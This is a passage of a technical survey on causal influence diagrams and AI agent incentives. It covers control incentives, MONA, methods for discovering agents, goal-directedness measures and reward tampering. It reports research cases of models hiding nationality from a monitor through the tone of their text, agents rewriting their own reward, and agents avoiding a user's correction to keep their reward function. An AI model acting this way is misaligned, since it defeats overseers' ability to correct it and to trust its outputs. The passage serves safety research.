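- With probability 0.1 it lands tails, so A is 0. Then A xor D is 1, and the utility is 3.

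The expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. This differs from 2.8, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on A. But the agent should still press the button, which is still worth 2.8, and every other policy also has the same expected utility as before.

The 1.2 comes from a strange intervention in which someone has to turn the coin over so that A stays as it would have been without the button press. In the original encoding, keeping the coin as it would have been without the press means leaving it alone. The agent cannot affect the coin in either encoding. The incentive on A measures what would happen if the agent pressed the button and one of the logical consequences of pressing did not follow, and the modeller created that consequence by choosing A. Whether the two encodings agree about interventions is a question for the theory of when two causal models describe the same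 system.

The example also shows why a path in the graph is not enough for an incentive. If the coin is fair, pressing is worth 2, and it would still be worth 2 if A kept the value it would have had without the press. The incentive disappears even though the graph is unchanged.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention has the same problem. With the original coin, the agent does not intend to influence A. If heads has a probability of only 0.1, however, pressing is worth 1.2. Not pressing, with A held at the value that pressing would have given it, is worth 1.8, so the agent counts as intending to influence A. In the original encoding, the agent does not intend to influence H with either coin.

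Banning variables like A would also rule out reasonable ones, such as the error in a weather forecast, which likewise combines the agent's decision with an outcome the agent cannot affect. A forecaster who is paid for accuracy has a control incentive on the error and none on the weather, and both conclusions seem right. The cases differ because the forecaster's pay depends on accuracy, whereas the button's utility is simpler to describe without A.

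### Splitting and merging variables

Refining a diagram with more variables can add incentives to the list. The fitness app's diagram has an arrow from calories to fitness. If the modeller adds a variable between them for what the user eats, the path runs through it, and an incentive on the user's diet becomes possible. The smaller diagram did not rule this incentive out, because it had no variable for diet. The path test can rule out incentives only on variables in the diagram, and nearly every arrow has intermediate variables that the diagram omits.

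Splitting a variable can also remove an apparent incentive to control it. The recommender's redesign depends on having one variable for the user's original opinions and another for the influenced ones. A modeller might merge them into a single "opinions" variable. The usual rule, as *From Local to Cluster* (2026) states it, draws an arrow from one group of variables to another whenever any member of the first has an arrow to any member of the second. The posts affect the influenced opinions, and the original opinions affect the predicted clicks, so the merged graph has a path from posts through opinions to predicted clicks and can no longer show why the redesign helps.

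If the program also uses information about the original opinions to choose posts, the merged graph has a loop, from opinions to posts and back. The path theorem does not apply to this graph, because it assumes there are no loops. *Efficient and Practical Clustering of Variables in Causal Graphs* (2026) notes that merging variables can create loops, and allows only merges that do not.

These false alarms affect the graph more than the definition. If the merged variable is a list of the old ones, setting it means setting every item on the list. In the redesigned system, recalculating utility with both opinions as they would have been under other posts still changes nothing, so there is no incentive on the list. But merging can hide an incentive when effects cancel out. Suppose an agent that launches an advertising campaign earns a fee of 1, plus the campaign's revenue of 1, minus its cost of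 1. Launching is worth 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. There is a control incentive on revenue, because the campaign would be worth 0 with no revenue, and one on cost, because it would be worth 2 with no cost. There is no incentive on the pair, because the campaign would still be worth 1 with neither.

Merging whole situations has a similar effect. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper analyses a question-answering system that earns reward for correct answers. If people read its answers and act on them, the system could gain by issuing self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a prediction of bankruptcy that scares off a company's investors. Armstrong proposed a remedy called a counterfactual oracle, which tosses a coin after each question:

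- In read mode, people read the answer and the reward is 0 whether or not it is correct.
- In reward mode, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with what happened and pays 1 or −1.

If each mode has its own diagram, safety follows directly from the missing arrows, since the world has no arrow to the reward in read mode and the answer has no arrow to the world in reward mode. A single diagram that includes the coin as a variable needs both arrows, because each is active for one result of the toss. That diagram has a path from the answer through the world to the reward, although under the definition the agent still has no incentive to control the world in either mode. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that influence diagrams are poorly suited to cases where one event determines the causal structure of later ones.

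These merges all keep every detail of the original variables, but merging the values of a single variable loses detail, and the modeller may need extra arrows to compensate. In an example from *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025), a data scientist treats two insurance plans as a single value, "cheap". The chance that the insurer accepts a claim can differ between the two plans, and the choice of company gives information about which plan a customer has. The equation for acceptance may therefore need the company as an extra input. In an influence diagram, the same repair can add an arrow directly from the decision to the utility, so that some of the decision's effect no longer passes through the variable whose values were merged.

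Sometimes a modeller has good reason to merge variables. *Clustering and Structural Robustness in Causal Diagrams* (2021) points out that people may not know enough about a subject to specify every relationship between individual variables. A coarse graph lets them avoid assumptions they can't support, but it rules out fewer incentives.

### When the design settles the arrows

The defence in *Agent Incentives*, that a system's design often settles its causal relationships, works well for the parts that engineers write themselves, because they can read the code to check whether the reward uses real or predicted clicks. Everitt and colleagues made a related point in 2019 about university admissions. An outsider may be unable to tell whether a university considers applicants' choice of department to fill places evenly or to favour one gender, but people who train a machine learning system know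 the objective they gave it and the information it receives.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use this kind of knowledge to design a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to maximize the sum of its present and future rewards, so it can reinforce an early action for setting up a trick later. MONA adjusts each action using only the immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. Applying the path test to both methods, Farquhar and colleagues find that an action has control incentives on all later states and rewards under ordinary training, but only on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval under MONA. They describe the redesigned recommender as a special case of MONA that uses approval and no reward from the environment.

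The researchers tested MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that reviewed synthetic loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it, and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. In the data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, so the model could score higher by hinting at nationality in the rewrite. Under ordinary training it did this by describing the same finances more harshly for some nationalities, and its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference.

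The researchers then generated the approval automatically. A frozen copy of the model read each rewritten application and made a decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval for the rewriting step. The agent again learned to smuggle in nationality, conveying it through the tone of the summary, and this swayed the frozen copy. The approval now depended on the summary through the copy's decision, a path missing from the original diagram. The theorem about MONA remained true but no longer applied to this system, even though the same engineers had built every part of it.

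MONA also depends on what counts as a step, because it removes incentives only for tricks that need several steps. If the model rewrote the application and decided on the loan in a single step, MONA would not remove the incentive to smuggle nationality. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. The division into steps is part of the training procedure as well as the diagram, so this choice of variables changes what the agent learns.

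We can learn less from a system's design about effects that pass through the outside world. The specification doesn't determine how much posts change people's opinions, or whether a click model has learned about those changes from its training data. Even inside a computer, agents can find connections that no designer intended. Players have found sequences of moves in *Super Mario World* that make the game run arbitrary code, and Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could in principle use this to rewrite its own reward. A diagram based on the game's design would not include this path from the agent's moves to its reward.

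The agent may also not match the diagram. The theorems describe optimal policies for the objective the modeller wrote down, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a "character" of its own might pursue tricks that its training never rewarded. Incentives can also depend on the agent's beliefs as much as on the facts, so an agent that wrongly believed it could influence the coin might act as though the arrow existed.

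A system's design helps in choosing between H and A when a variable corresponds to a separate part. The button and the coin are separate devices, and someone can turn the coin over without touching the button, which is a reason to prefer H. No such part corresponds to "the user's opinions", which engineers could divide by topic, strength or date. When the structure is uncertain, Everitt and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for several possible graphs, which is practical because the path test takes little work. The button example is a reason to repeat the analysis for several lists of variables too.

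## Which parts of a system count as the agent

The path test for incentives starts from a diagram in which one variable is already marked as a decision and others as utilities. Marking them is easy for a chess program but harder for a system that engineers assemble from several components and train in stages, because it may not be obvious which component makes the decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes identifying agents by experiment. It describes them as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm fits this description because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

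### A mouse on ice

Testing for this kind of adaptation requires variables for how the world works as well as for what happens in it. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which stands for how the ordinary variable depends on its causes.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares on an icy floor and chooses to go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it does not. There are three ordinary variables, each with its own mechanism:

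- The mouse's choice, whose mechanism is the mouse's decision rule.
- The mouse's position, whose mechanism is p.
- The mouse's utility, whose mechanism is q.

Going right earns 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 on average, and going left earns 0.3. If q drops to 0.1, these numbers swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. The numbers also swap if q stays at 0.9 and p drops to 0.25, because the mouse then usually slips to the side it did not choose. The decision rule therefore depends on both p and q.

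The mouse has to know about a change to adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues make this precise by imagining that the mouse plays the game many times and learns only from earlier rounds. Changing a mechanism means changing it in every round, so the mouse has time to learn. Setting an ordinary variable means interfering in a single round after the mouse has finished learning, so the mouse cannot adapt.

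### From experiments to roles

The procedure for discovering agents has three steps:

1. Find the arrows. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed, vary one of the pair and check whether the other changes.
2. Find the terminal arrows, which identify what an agent values for its own sake. An arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism is terminal if it passes two tests. V's mechanism must still respond to W's mechanism when W no longer affects any other ordinary variable, and it must stop responding when V no longer affects any.
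3. Assign the roles. If a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's mechanism, V is a decision and W is a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent, and all other variables are chance events.

The arrow from q to the mouse's decision rule is terminal because it passes both tests. Utility affects no other variable, so the first test has nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds to q. In the second test, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, and the mouse then has no reason to respond to q. The arrow from p fails the first test because the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the floor is once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The procedure therefore labels the choice a decision, the cheese a utility and the position a chance event, as a human modeller would.

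Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, linked by paths from decisions to utilities, and different agents' groups are separate. This allows the procedure to tell agents apart.
2. Agents respond optimally to every change in a mechanism, in every situation they could face. Otherwise a change in what pays best might not show up in their behaviour.
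3. Agents break ties in a fixed order. Otherwise an indifferent mouse might switch sides for no reason, and this would look like a response.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal arrows. This prevents the procedure from labelling other variables as decisions.
5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. The proof uses this to expose a decision by making each variable on a path copy the one before it, and then reversing the payoff.

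The fourth assumption comes close to assuming the answer, since it stipulates that only decisions pass the test for being a decision. The first excludes some systems that matter for alignment. In an assistance game, for example, a robot helps a human whose preferences it cannot observe directly. Because the two share a utility function, the procedure finds one agent instead of two. It also misses an agent whose choice affects its own utility only by changing how another agent behaves.

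The fifth assumption is hard to satisfy outside software. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) points out that variables in real data often have no well-defined interventions. This procedure also requires interventions on the variables' mechanisms. A LessWrong critique of *Discovering Agents* argues that a mechanism is purely the modeller's invention if nobody can intervene on it and people observe it only through its ordinary variable. This objection is weaker for a simulated environment, where engineers can edit the mechanisms and retrain the agent.

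### Roles depend on the list of variables

Even a perfect experimenter has to start from a list of variables. Kenton and colleagues show why the choice of variables matters with the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines what kind of thermometer the factory makes, and the kind of thermometer determines whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
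|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The thermometer is a chance event in the first model, a decision in the second and a utility in the third. All three classifications are reasonable. If people started measuring temperature on a different scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint and the factory would make a different thermometer. In a model without the blueprint, this adaptation is attributed to the thermometer, because the thermometer's mechanism then includes everything that leads to its being made.

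In the comments on his post *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zac Kenton expects that coarser variables may change the number of agents and the roles of variables, but not whether there is any agent at all, though he had no results on this. The expectation fails in at least one extreme case. If the blueprint is the only variable in the model, it has nothing to affect, and the agent disappears. The paper itself is more cautious, and the abstract of its journal version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, limits the claim to discovering agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

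The modeller also has to decide how much of a system's history to include. If a heater started cooling the room instead, an existing thermostat would not adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement learning system as an agent during training, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer changes.

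This distinction is hard to apply to a language model that has fixed weights but can read about a change in its circumstances and adjust. The model is not an agent if its policy is the complete mapping from what it reads to what it writes, because that mapping never changes, but it is an agent if its policy is how it behaves after reading about its circumstances, since that behavior does adapt.

### One recommender diagram, two verdicts

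Including mechanism variables can reverse a conclusion about safety. By the path test, the recommender whose utility is predicted clicks has no incentive to control users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the click model came from, which the diagram does not specify.

In a variant of the earlier example with invented click numbers, a moderate user clicks on only two partisan posts instead of four. A click model trained on long sessions still predicts eight clicks for partisan posts, so the program chooses them. If posts had no effect on people's opinions, a model trained the same way would predict two clicks, and the program would choose balanced posts. The program's policy therefore adapts to how posts change opinions. In the graph of mechanisms, a path runs from the way opinions respond to posts, through the click model, to the policy. Kenton and colleagues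 interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user.

Now suppose the engineers use only clicks from the start of each session, before opinions have had time to change. The click model then predicts three clicks for balanced posts and two for partisan ones, whether or not posts affect opinions later. The program therefore chooses balanced posts either way, and the path disappears. The ordinary influence diagram is the same in both cases.

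The unfavourable verdict applies to the program together with the training of its click model. If the click model is fixed, the program's policy does not respond to how posts affect opinions, so the original verdict is correct for this narrower system. But a company that regularly retrains its click model on new data is running the broader system.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no mechanisms other than those of decisions have incoming arrows. They add that this is often a reasonable assumption, because researchers commonly treat mechanisms as independent. It is less reasonable when the utility comes from training. For example, a reward model fitted to human ratings depends on how people rate, so it violates the condition in the same way as the click model.

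### One agent or two?

The second reversal concerns actor-critic systems, a common reinforcement learning design in which an actor chooses an action and a critic predicts the reward for each possible action. In the one-step version that Kenton and colleagues study, the action affects a state, and the state determines the reward. The actor's objective is to maximize the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's objective is to minimize its squared error, (R − Y)², where R is the real reward and Y is the prediction.

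There are three ways to draw this system:

| Diagram | Who is an agent | Incentive to control the state and the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Critic only | The critic, with the actor as a chance event | None |
| Actor and critic | Both, with different utilities | The test does not apply, because it covers only one agent |
| Whole system | One combined agent whose utility is the reward | Yes, on both |

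In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the critic-only diagram to question whether incentive analysis is reliable. The diagram looks reasonable but leads to a wrong conclusion, because in practice the system learns to steer towards states with high reward.

The discovery procedure rejects the diagram in which only the critic makes a decision. The actor's choice is also a decision, because the actor changes its rule when the critic's predictions are scored differently. The procedure also shows that the actor and critic control the state together, and that neither adapts its actions to the state alone. If an experimenter changes which action leads to the best state, the actor changes its behavior only if the critic can relearn, because the actor follows the critic's predictions.

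Kenton and colleagues describe the whole-system diagram as accurate though less detailed, but do not prove that it is a legitimate simplification. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves this by showing that each change to a mechanism in the coarse model corresponds to at least one change in the detailed model, and that the two models then predict the same outcomes. In the coarse model, the combined agent's policy is always the best response for obtaining the real reward. The two-agent and whole-system diagrams are therefore compatible, while the critic-only diagram assigns the roles incorrectly.

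Coarse descriptions can also create spurious agents. Jørgensen and colleagues note that any variable counts as a rational agent if its utility is constant, since every policy is then optimal. They call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour, given what it observes, differs between some settings of the other mechanisms. They prove that a coarse variable is at most a trivial agent if the detailed mechanisms behind it never respond to anything and the translation loses no information about the variable's causes.

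Suppose a thermostat turns on the heating below 18°C, but the model records every temperature between 10°C and 20°C only as "cool". If half of the cool readings in a mild winter are below 18°C, the heating is on for half of them. If nine-tenths are below 18°C in a hard winter, it is on for nine-tenths. In this coarse model, the thermostat seems to have changed its policy in response to the weather, although its rule is the same.

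Whether a group behaves like one agent can also be a matter of degree, and can depend on how the group makes decisions. In a simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens vote on how much to pollute. The researchers change the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and predict the results by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with a baseline that assumes nothing changes, this model reduces the error by 95% under a voting system that charges people for the effect of their votes on others, and by 89% when the median vote wins. When a random citizen decides for the whole country, the model does 9% worse than the baseline.

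### The same model without mechanism variables

The modeller must also specify which variables are mechanisms before running the discovery procedure. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that a modeller can write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure's result depends on this choice. In their version of the mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees where it is before moving. If the cheese's location is a mechanism and the mouse's movement is a response to it, the procedure identifies an agent. If both are ordinary variables, it identifies none, although the causal structure is essentially the same.

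Ryan Carey, one of the researchers behind the path test, had raised a related problem in the comments on Kenton's post. It is unclear, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, replied that a repeated game gives a natural way to identify the mechanisms. The paper's example is a program that repeatedly chooses an arm of a slot machine and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on what happened in the first. If the modeller leaves out the first round's choice and reward, the policy depends directly on how the machine pays out. The modeller then merges the two rounds' mechanisms, so that intervening on a mechanism changes it in both rounds.

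This derivation works well when a situation actually repeats, as it does in training. But someone still has to decide what counts as another round of the same game. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, each new location of the cheese could count as a new observation in the same game or as a change to the game itself.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that does not need mechanism variables. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The modeller picks a variable that might be a decision and a utility function that it might be optimizing. The calculation then has three steps:

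1. For each level of expected utility that the system could achieve, find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it pursues the goal.
2. Find which of these policies best predicts what the system actually does.
3. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats all options as equally likely.

For a single decision D with n options, the result is

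MEG = max E[log π(D | observations) − log(1/n)],

where the maximum is over the policies π from the first step, and the expectation is over the system's real behaviour. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is a policy that also does so 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because the measure counts the worst possible performance as equally strong evidence that the behaviour is not accidental.

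The score stays the same if the modeller multiplies the utility function by a nonzero number or adds a constant to it. The score is zero if the system cannot affect its utility. If the utility function is unknown, the modeller can choose some target variables and use the highest score that any utility function of those variables gives.

The results still depend on which variables the modeller chooses. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the target is the system's own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. A system may also get a misleadingly low score if it pursues something nobody thought to measure.

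Splitting a single value can change the score. Suppose a modeller replaces "right" with "right, fast" and "right, slow", which are equally good ways to reach the cheese. The perfect mouse now has three options, so random guessing scores log(1/3). When the cheese is on the left, the best policy predicts the mouse's movement with certainty, for a gain of log 3 = 1.10. When it is on the right, the policy gives each speed a probability of one half, for a gain of log 1.5 = 0.41. The average gain is 0.75 instead of 0.69, although the mouse behaves exactly as before.

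Measured goal-directedness also depends on the choice of utility function. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a small grid world with a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the goal-directedness score for the real reward function fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because an easier task provides less evidence of deliberate pursuit. When they searched over utility functions instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares alone.

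MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as measuring the evidence a set of variables provides about goal-directedness. This is sensible, because a low score does not show that a system has no goals. The earlier *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) tests whether a system's dynamics are consistent with having beliefs about hidden facts and acting optimally on them, but it also leaves an important choice to the modeller, who has to specify the decision problem the system is supposed to be solving.

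### Is agency always relative to a frame?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reliance on the modeller's choices is unavoidable. It defines an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. It argues that each of these four conditions depends on a further choice.

1. Boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Engineers can similarly count all the layers of a neural network as the agent, or only the last few.
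2. Source of action. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. For the general case, Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents*, where the answer depends on the choice of variables.
3. Goal. Any system can be described as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C might have the goal of setting it to 20°C. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
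4. Adaptation. A fixed policy produces different actions in different states, which might count as adapting. But it always produces the same action in the same state, which might count as not adapting.

Together, these four choices form a reference frame. Since agency requires all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of it is relative to a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to future work.

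Some of the premises are stronger than others. Moving the boundary changes which system is being described, so two boundaries can give different answers without contradicting each other. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their argument does not rest on the boundary alone. The fourth premise may only show that "adaptive" has two meanings, and whether a given policy is adaptive has a definite answer under each. The second and third premises are more convincing, because the thermometer and the constant utility function are clear examples of the problem.

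The weakest step in Abel and colleagues' argument is from "agency depends on a choice" to "the choice is arbitrary", which they assert for several of the conditions. Speed also depends on a choice of reference frame, but physicists have exact rules for converting it between frames. The best reply is therefore to accept that agency is relative and look for similar rules. The proof about actor-critic systems provides one, since it converts a two-agent description into a one-agent description without ruling out either. Experiments can also show that some descriptions are wrong, as they do for the critic-only diagram.

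Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reply more directly. They object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective and not of the system itself. This describes a consequence of the view, which Abel and colleagues could simply accept. But Kagan and colleagues also offer an alternative, a condition that they believe any agent must meet because of its internal workings. They sort systems into three classes:

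- Class I systems react to their inputs and have no memory.
- Class II systems have memory, but the rule by which they process information is fixed.
- Class III systems change their own rule as a result of their activity. Only these can be agents.

Under this condition, a system's class depends on more than its behaviour, but it still depends on the choice of variables. A neural network that learns as it runs is in Class III if its weights are part of its rule, because the rule then changes. It is in Class II if its weights are part of its memory, because the learning algorithm is then a fixed rule that updates the memory. MacDermott and colleagues found the same ambiguity in mechanism variables. Kagan and colleagues' own examples are also hard to separate. They put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term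 for on/off control.

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning also treats the agent and the environment symmetrically. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from past interactions to actions, and an environment as a function from past interactions to observations. Swapping the names of the actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. Any difference between them must come from something outside these definitions, such as goals or adaptation.

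*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises the possibility of an infinite regress, since if an outside agent has to draw the boundary around a system, another agent has to draw the boundary around that one. The paper sets the boundary problem aside and formalizes how a system starts its own actions. The regress is less of a problem if a frame is just a mathematical object, like a coordinate system. Someone has to choose a frame to write down a description, but the facts it describes do not depend on anyone having chosen one.

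*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes these choices part of its formal definitions. It examines whether a system can keep itself within safe limits, whether it remains a stable object, and whether its actions affect the outside world. The answers depend on what counts as outside, which coarse labels count as objects, two time horizons, and the policy that maintains the system. The paper compares systems only when these choices match. By this standard, a fair comparison between a thermostat and a trained policy would include the design or training process for both or for neither.

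## Reward tampering and where the reward function is drawn

After deciding which parts of a system count as the agent, a modeller must decide which part of the world counts as the reward function. In reinforcement learning, this is usually a program on a nearby computer that turns information about the world into a number, and the agent learns to make that number large. The agent could do this by completing its task, or by interfering with the program or its inputs. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call this interference reward tampering and ask which agent designs have an incentive for it.

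### What counts as tampering

The analysis starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each time step t, the world is in a state Sₜ and the agent takes an action Aₜ. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state yields a reward, and the agent maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

This model has a single reward function that never changes. Everitt and colleagues add four things:

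- Θₜ is the implemented reward function at time t, the one the computer actually runs. The agent receives the reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ).
- Θ∗ is the intended reward function, which would give the same state a reward of R(Sₜ; Θ∗).
- A transition rule gives the probability of each new implemented function, given the old one, the intended one, the state and the action. It covers corrections by the user as well as changes by the agent.
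- The intended conditions are a set of state-action pairs. As long as the agent keeps to them, the designers hope that the implemented function will end up matching the intended one.

An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking an intended condition. Influence alone is not tampering, because an agent that goes to its user for a correction also influences its reward function, in a way the designers want.

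### Four agents among rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a gridworld, a small world of squares, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. The reward is

θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area,

where each parameter is either +1 or −1. By mistake, the parameters start at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. When the agent walks onto the user's square, the user corrects them to +1 and −1. Two other squares each flip one parameter when the agent steps on them. The intended conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on the flipping squares.

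To compare designs, suppose the environment contains one diamond and two rocks, the agent has time to move all three, and only the final reward counts.

| Agent | Behaviour | Implemented reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1 and gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current-reward, considers its future changes | Avoids the user and gathers the rocks | 2 | −2 |
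| Current-reward, ignores its future changes | Passes the user and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Direct learning | Goes to the user and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The standard agent maximizes the reward it will actually receive. It can get at most 3, when both parameters are +1 and everything is in the goal area, so it steps on the square that flips the diamond parameter.

Current-reward agents use a remedy that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs that can rewrite all of their own code. At time k, the agent evaluates predicted future states with its current reward function, so it maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Its objective can change from one step to the next, so it may push rocks into the goal area and later remove them. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and distinguish two kinds of agent by how they plan for it.

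A TI-considering agent predicts that it will later pursue whatever reward function it has by then. It still judges the results by its current function, which likes rocks and dislikes diamonds:

- If it visits the user, it will go on to gather the diamond, which is worth −1.
- If it flips the diamond parameter, it will go on to gather everything, which is worth 2 − 1 = 1.
- If it leaves the parameters alone, it will gather both rocks, which is worth 2.

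The agent therefore stays away from the user and the flipping squares. Under the definition this is still tampering, because the agent blocks a correction by walking around the user. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would protect their goals in this way.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will keep its current objective forever. It expects to gather two rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to flip anything. The direct route to the rocks runs through the user's square, where the agent is corrected, and from then on it gathers the diamond. The result is good only because the user stands on that route. Otherwise, the agent would have no reason to detour and would gather the rocks.

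A direct-learning agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's behaviour as evidence about it. The model replaces the variables for the implemented function with variables for user-provided data. If the agent initially thinks the user is equally likely to want only diamonds or only rocks, any collection it gathers without asking is worth 0 on average. If it asks first, it gets 1 or 2 with equal probability, or 1.5 on average, so it goes straight to the user.

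This agent cannot tamper with the intended reward function, because its actions do not change what the designers intended. But it never observes that function, so it cannot learn from experience how the data relate to the function. Direct learning therefore requires the designers to specify this relationship, including what untampered data look like. If they assume that all data come from a user acting sensibly, the agent will also trust data that it has corrupted. The agent also has an incentive to make the data more informative, which is usually welcome but could lead it to interrogate the user by force.

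A related design, the counterfactual agent, avoids having to specify this relationship. It predicts which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, and optimizes that function. It can learn to make this prediction from experience, provided users' updates work the same way under the agent's actual policy as under the safe one.

### Three missing arrows

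Everitt and colleagues use the path test for incentives to establish what each design has reason to influence. For the current-reward agents, they need assumptions that each rule out an arrow in the diagram:

| Assumption | Missing arrow | What can happen if the arrow exists |
|---|---|---|
| Private | From the implemented reward function to later states | The agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate |
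| Uninformative | From the intended reward function to states | The agent changes its reward function because the user's reaction reveals something useful |
| State-based | From later implemented reward functions to the rewards that the current one assigns | The agent protects its reward function because the function itself penalizes changes |

If all three assumptions hold, the only incentive a TI-considering agent can have concerning its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence the function at all. This result requires only the private and state-based assumptions, because the agent plans as though it will not see its later reward functions.

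Designers can easily break the state-based assumption while trying to prevent tampering. Suppose they subtract 5 from the reward whenever the parameters differ from their original values. The TI-ignoring agent now expects 2 − 5 = −3 if it passes the user and 2 if it walks around, so the penalty gives it a reason to avoid correction.

Whether an arrow is missing depends on what the modeller includes in each variable. Everitt and colleagues suggest that, for an agent in the wider world, the state could be the physical state of the entire universe. That state would include the computer that stores the reward function, so nobody could change the function without changing the state, and the private assumption would be false. To keep the assumption, the modeller has to leave this computer out of the state.

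The private assumption can also fail after a change of coordinates. Suppose the state in the simplified game consists of the number of diamonds and the number of rocks in the goal area. A modeller could instead record the points from diamonds and the points from rocks. This loses no information, because each parameter is +1 or −1, and dividing the points by the parameter gives the number of objects.

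If the state is the scoreboard, the reward is the total on the board, whatever the parameters are. When a TI-ignoring agent evaluates a future scoreboard with its current reward function, it therefore gets the future total. It predicts a total of 3 if it flips the diamond parameter and gathers everything, and at most 2 if it leaves the parameters alone, so it tampers, even though it follows the same procedure as before.

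The private assumption fails because flipping a parameter now changes the scoreboard directly, which adds an arrow from the reward function to the state. Engineers could easily build this version by accident, for example by training an agent to predict a video game screen that displays the score.

### Folding the reward function into the state

A modeller can go further and include the reward function's parameters in the state. Let Xₜ = (Sₜ, Θₜ) be the new state, which lists the positions of all the objects and the two parameters, and let r(Xₜ) = R(Sₜ; Θₜ) be the reward. The user always wants diamonds in this example, so the intended function is constant and can be built into the transition rule. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and r never changes, so the result is a standard Markov decision process.

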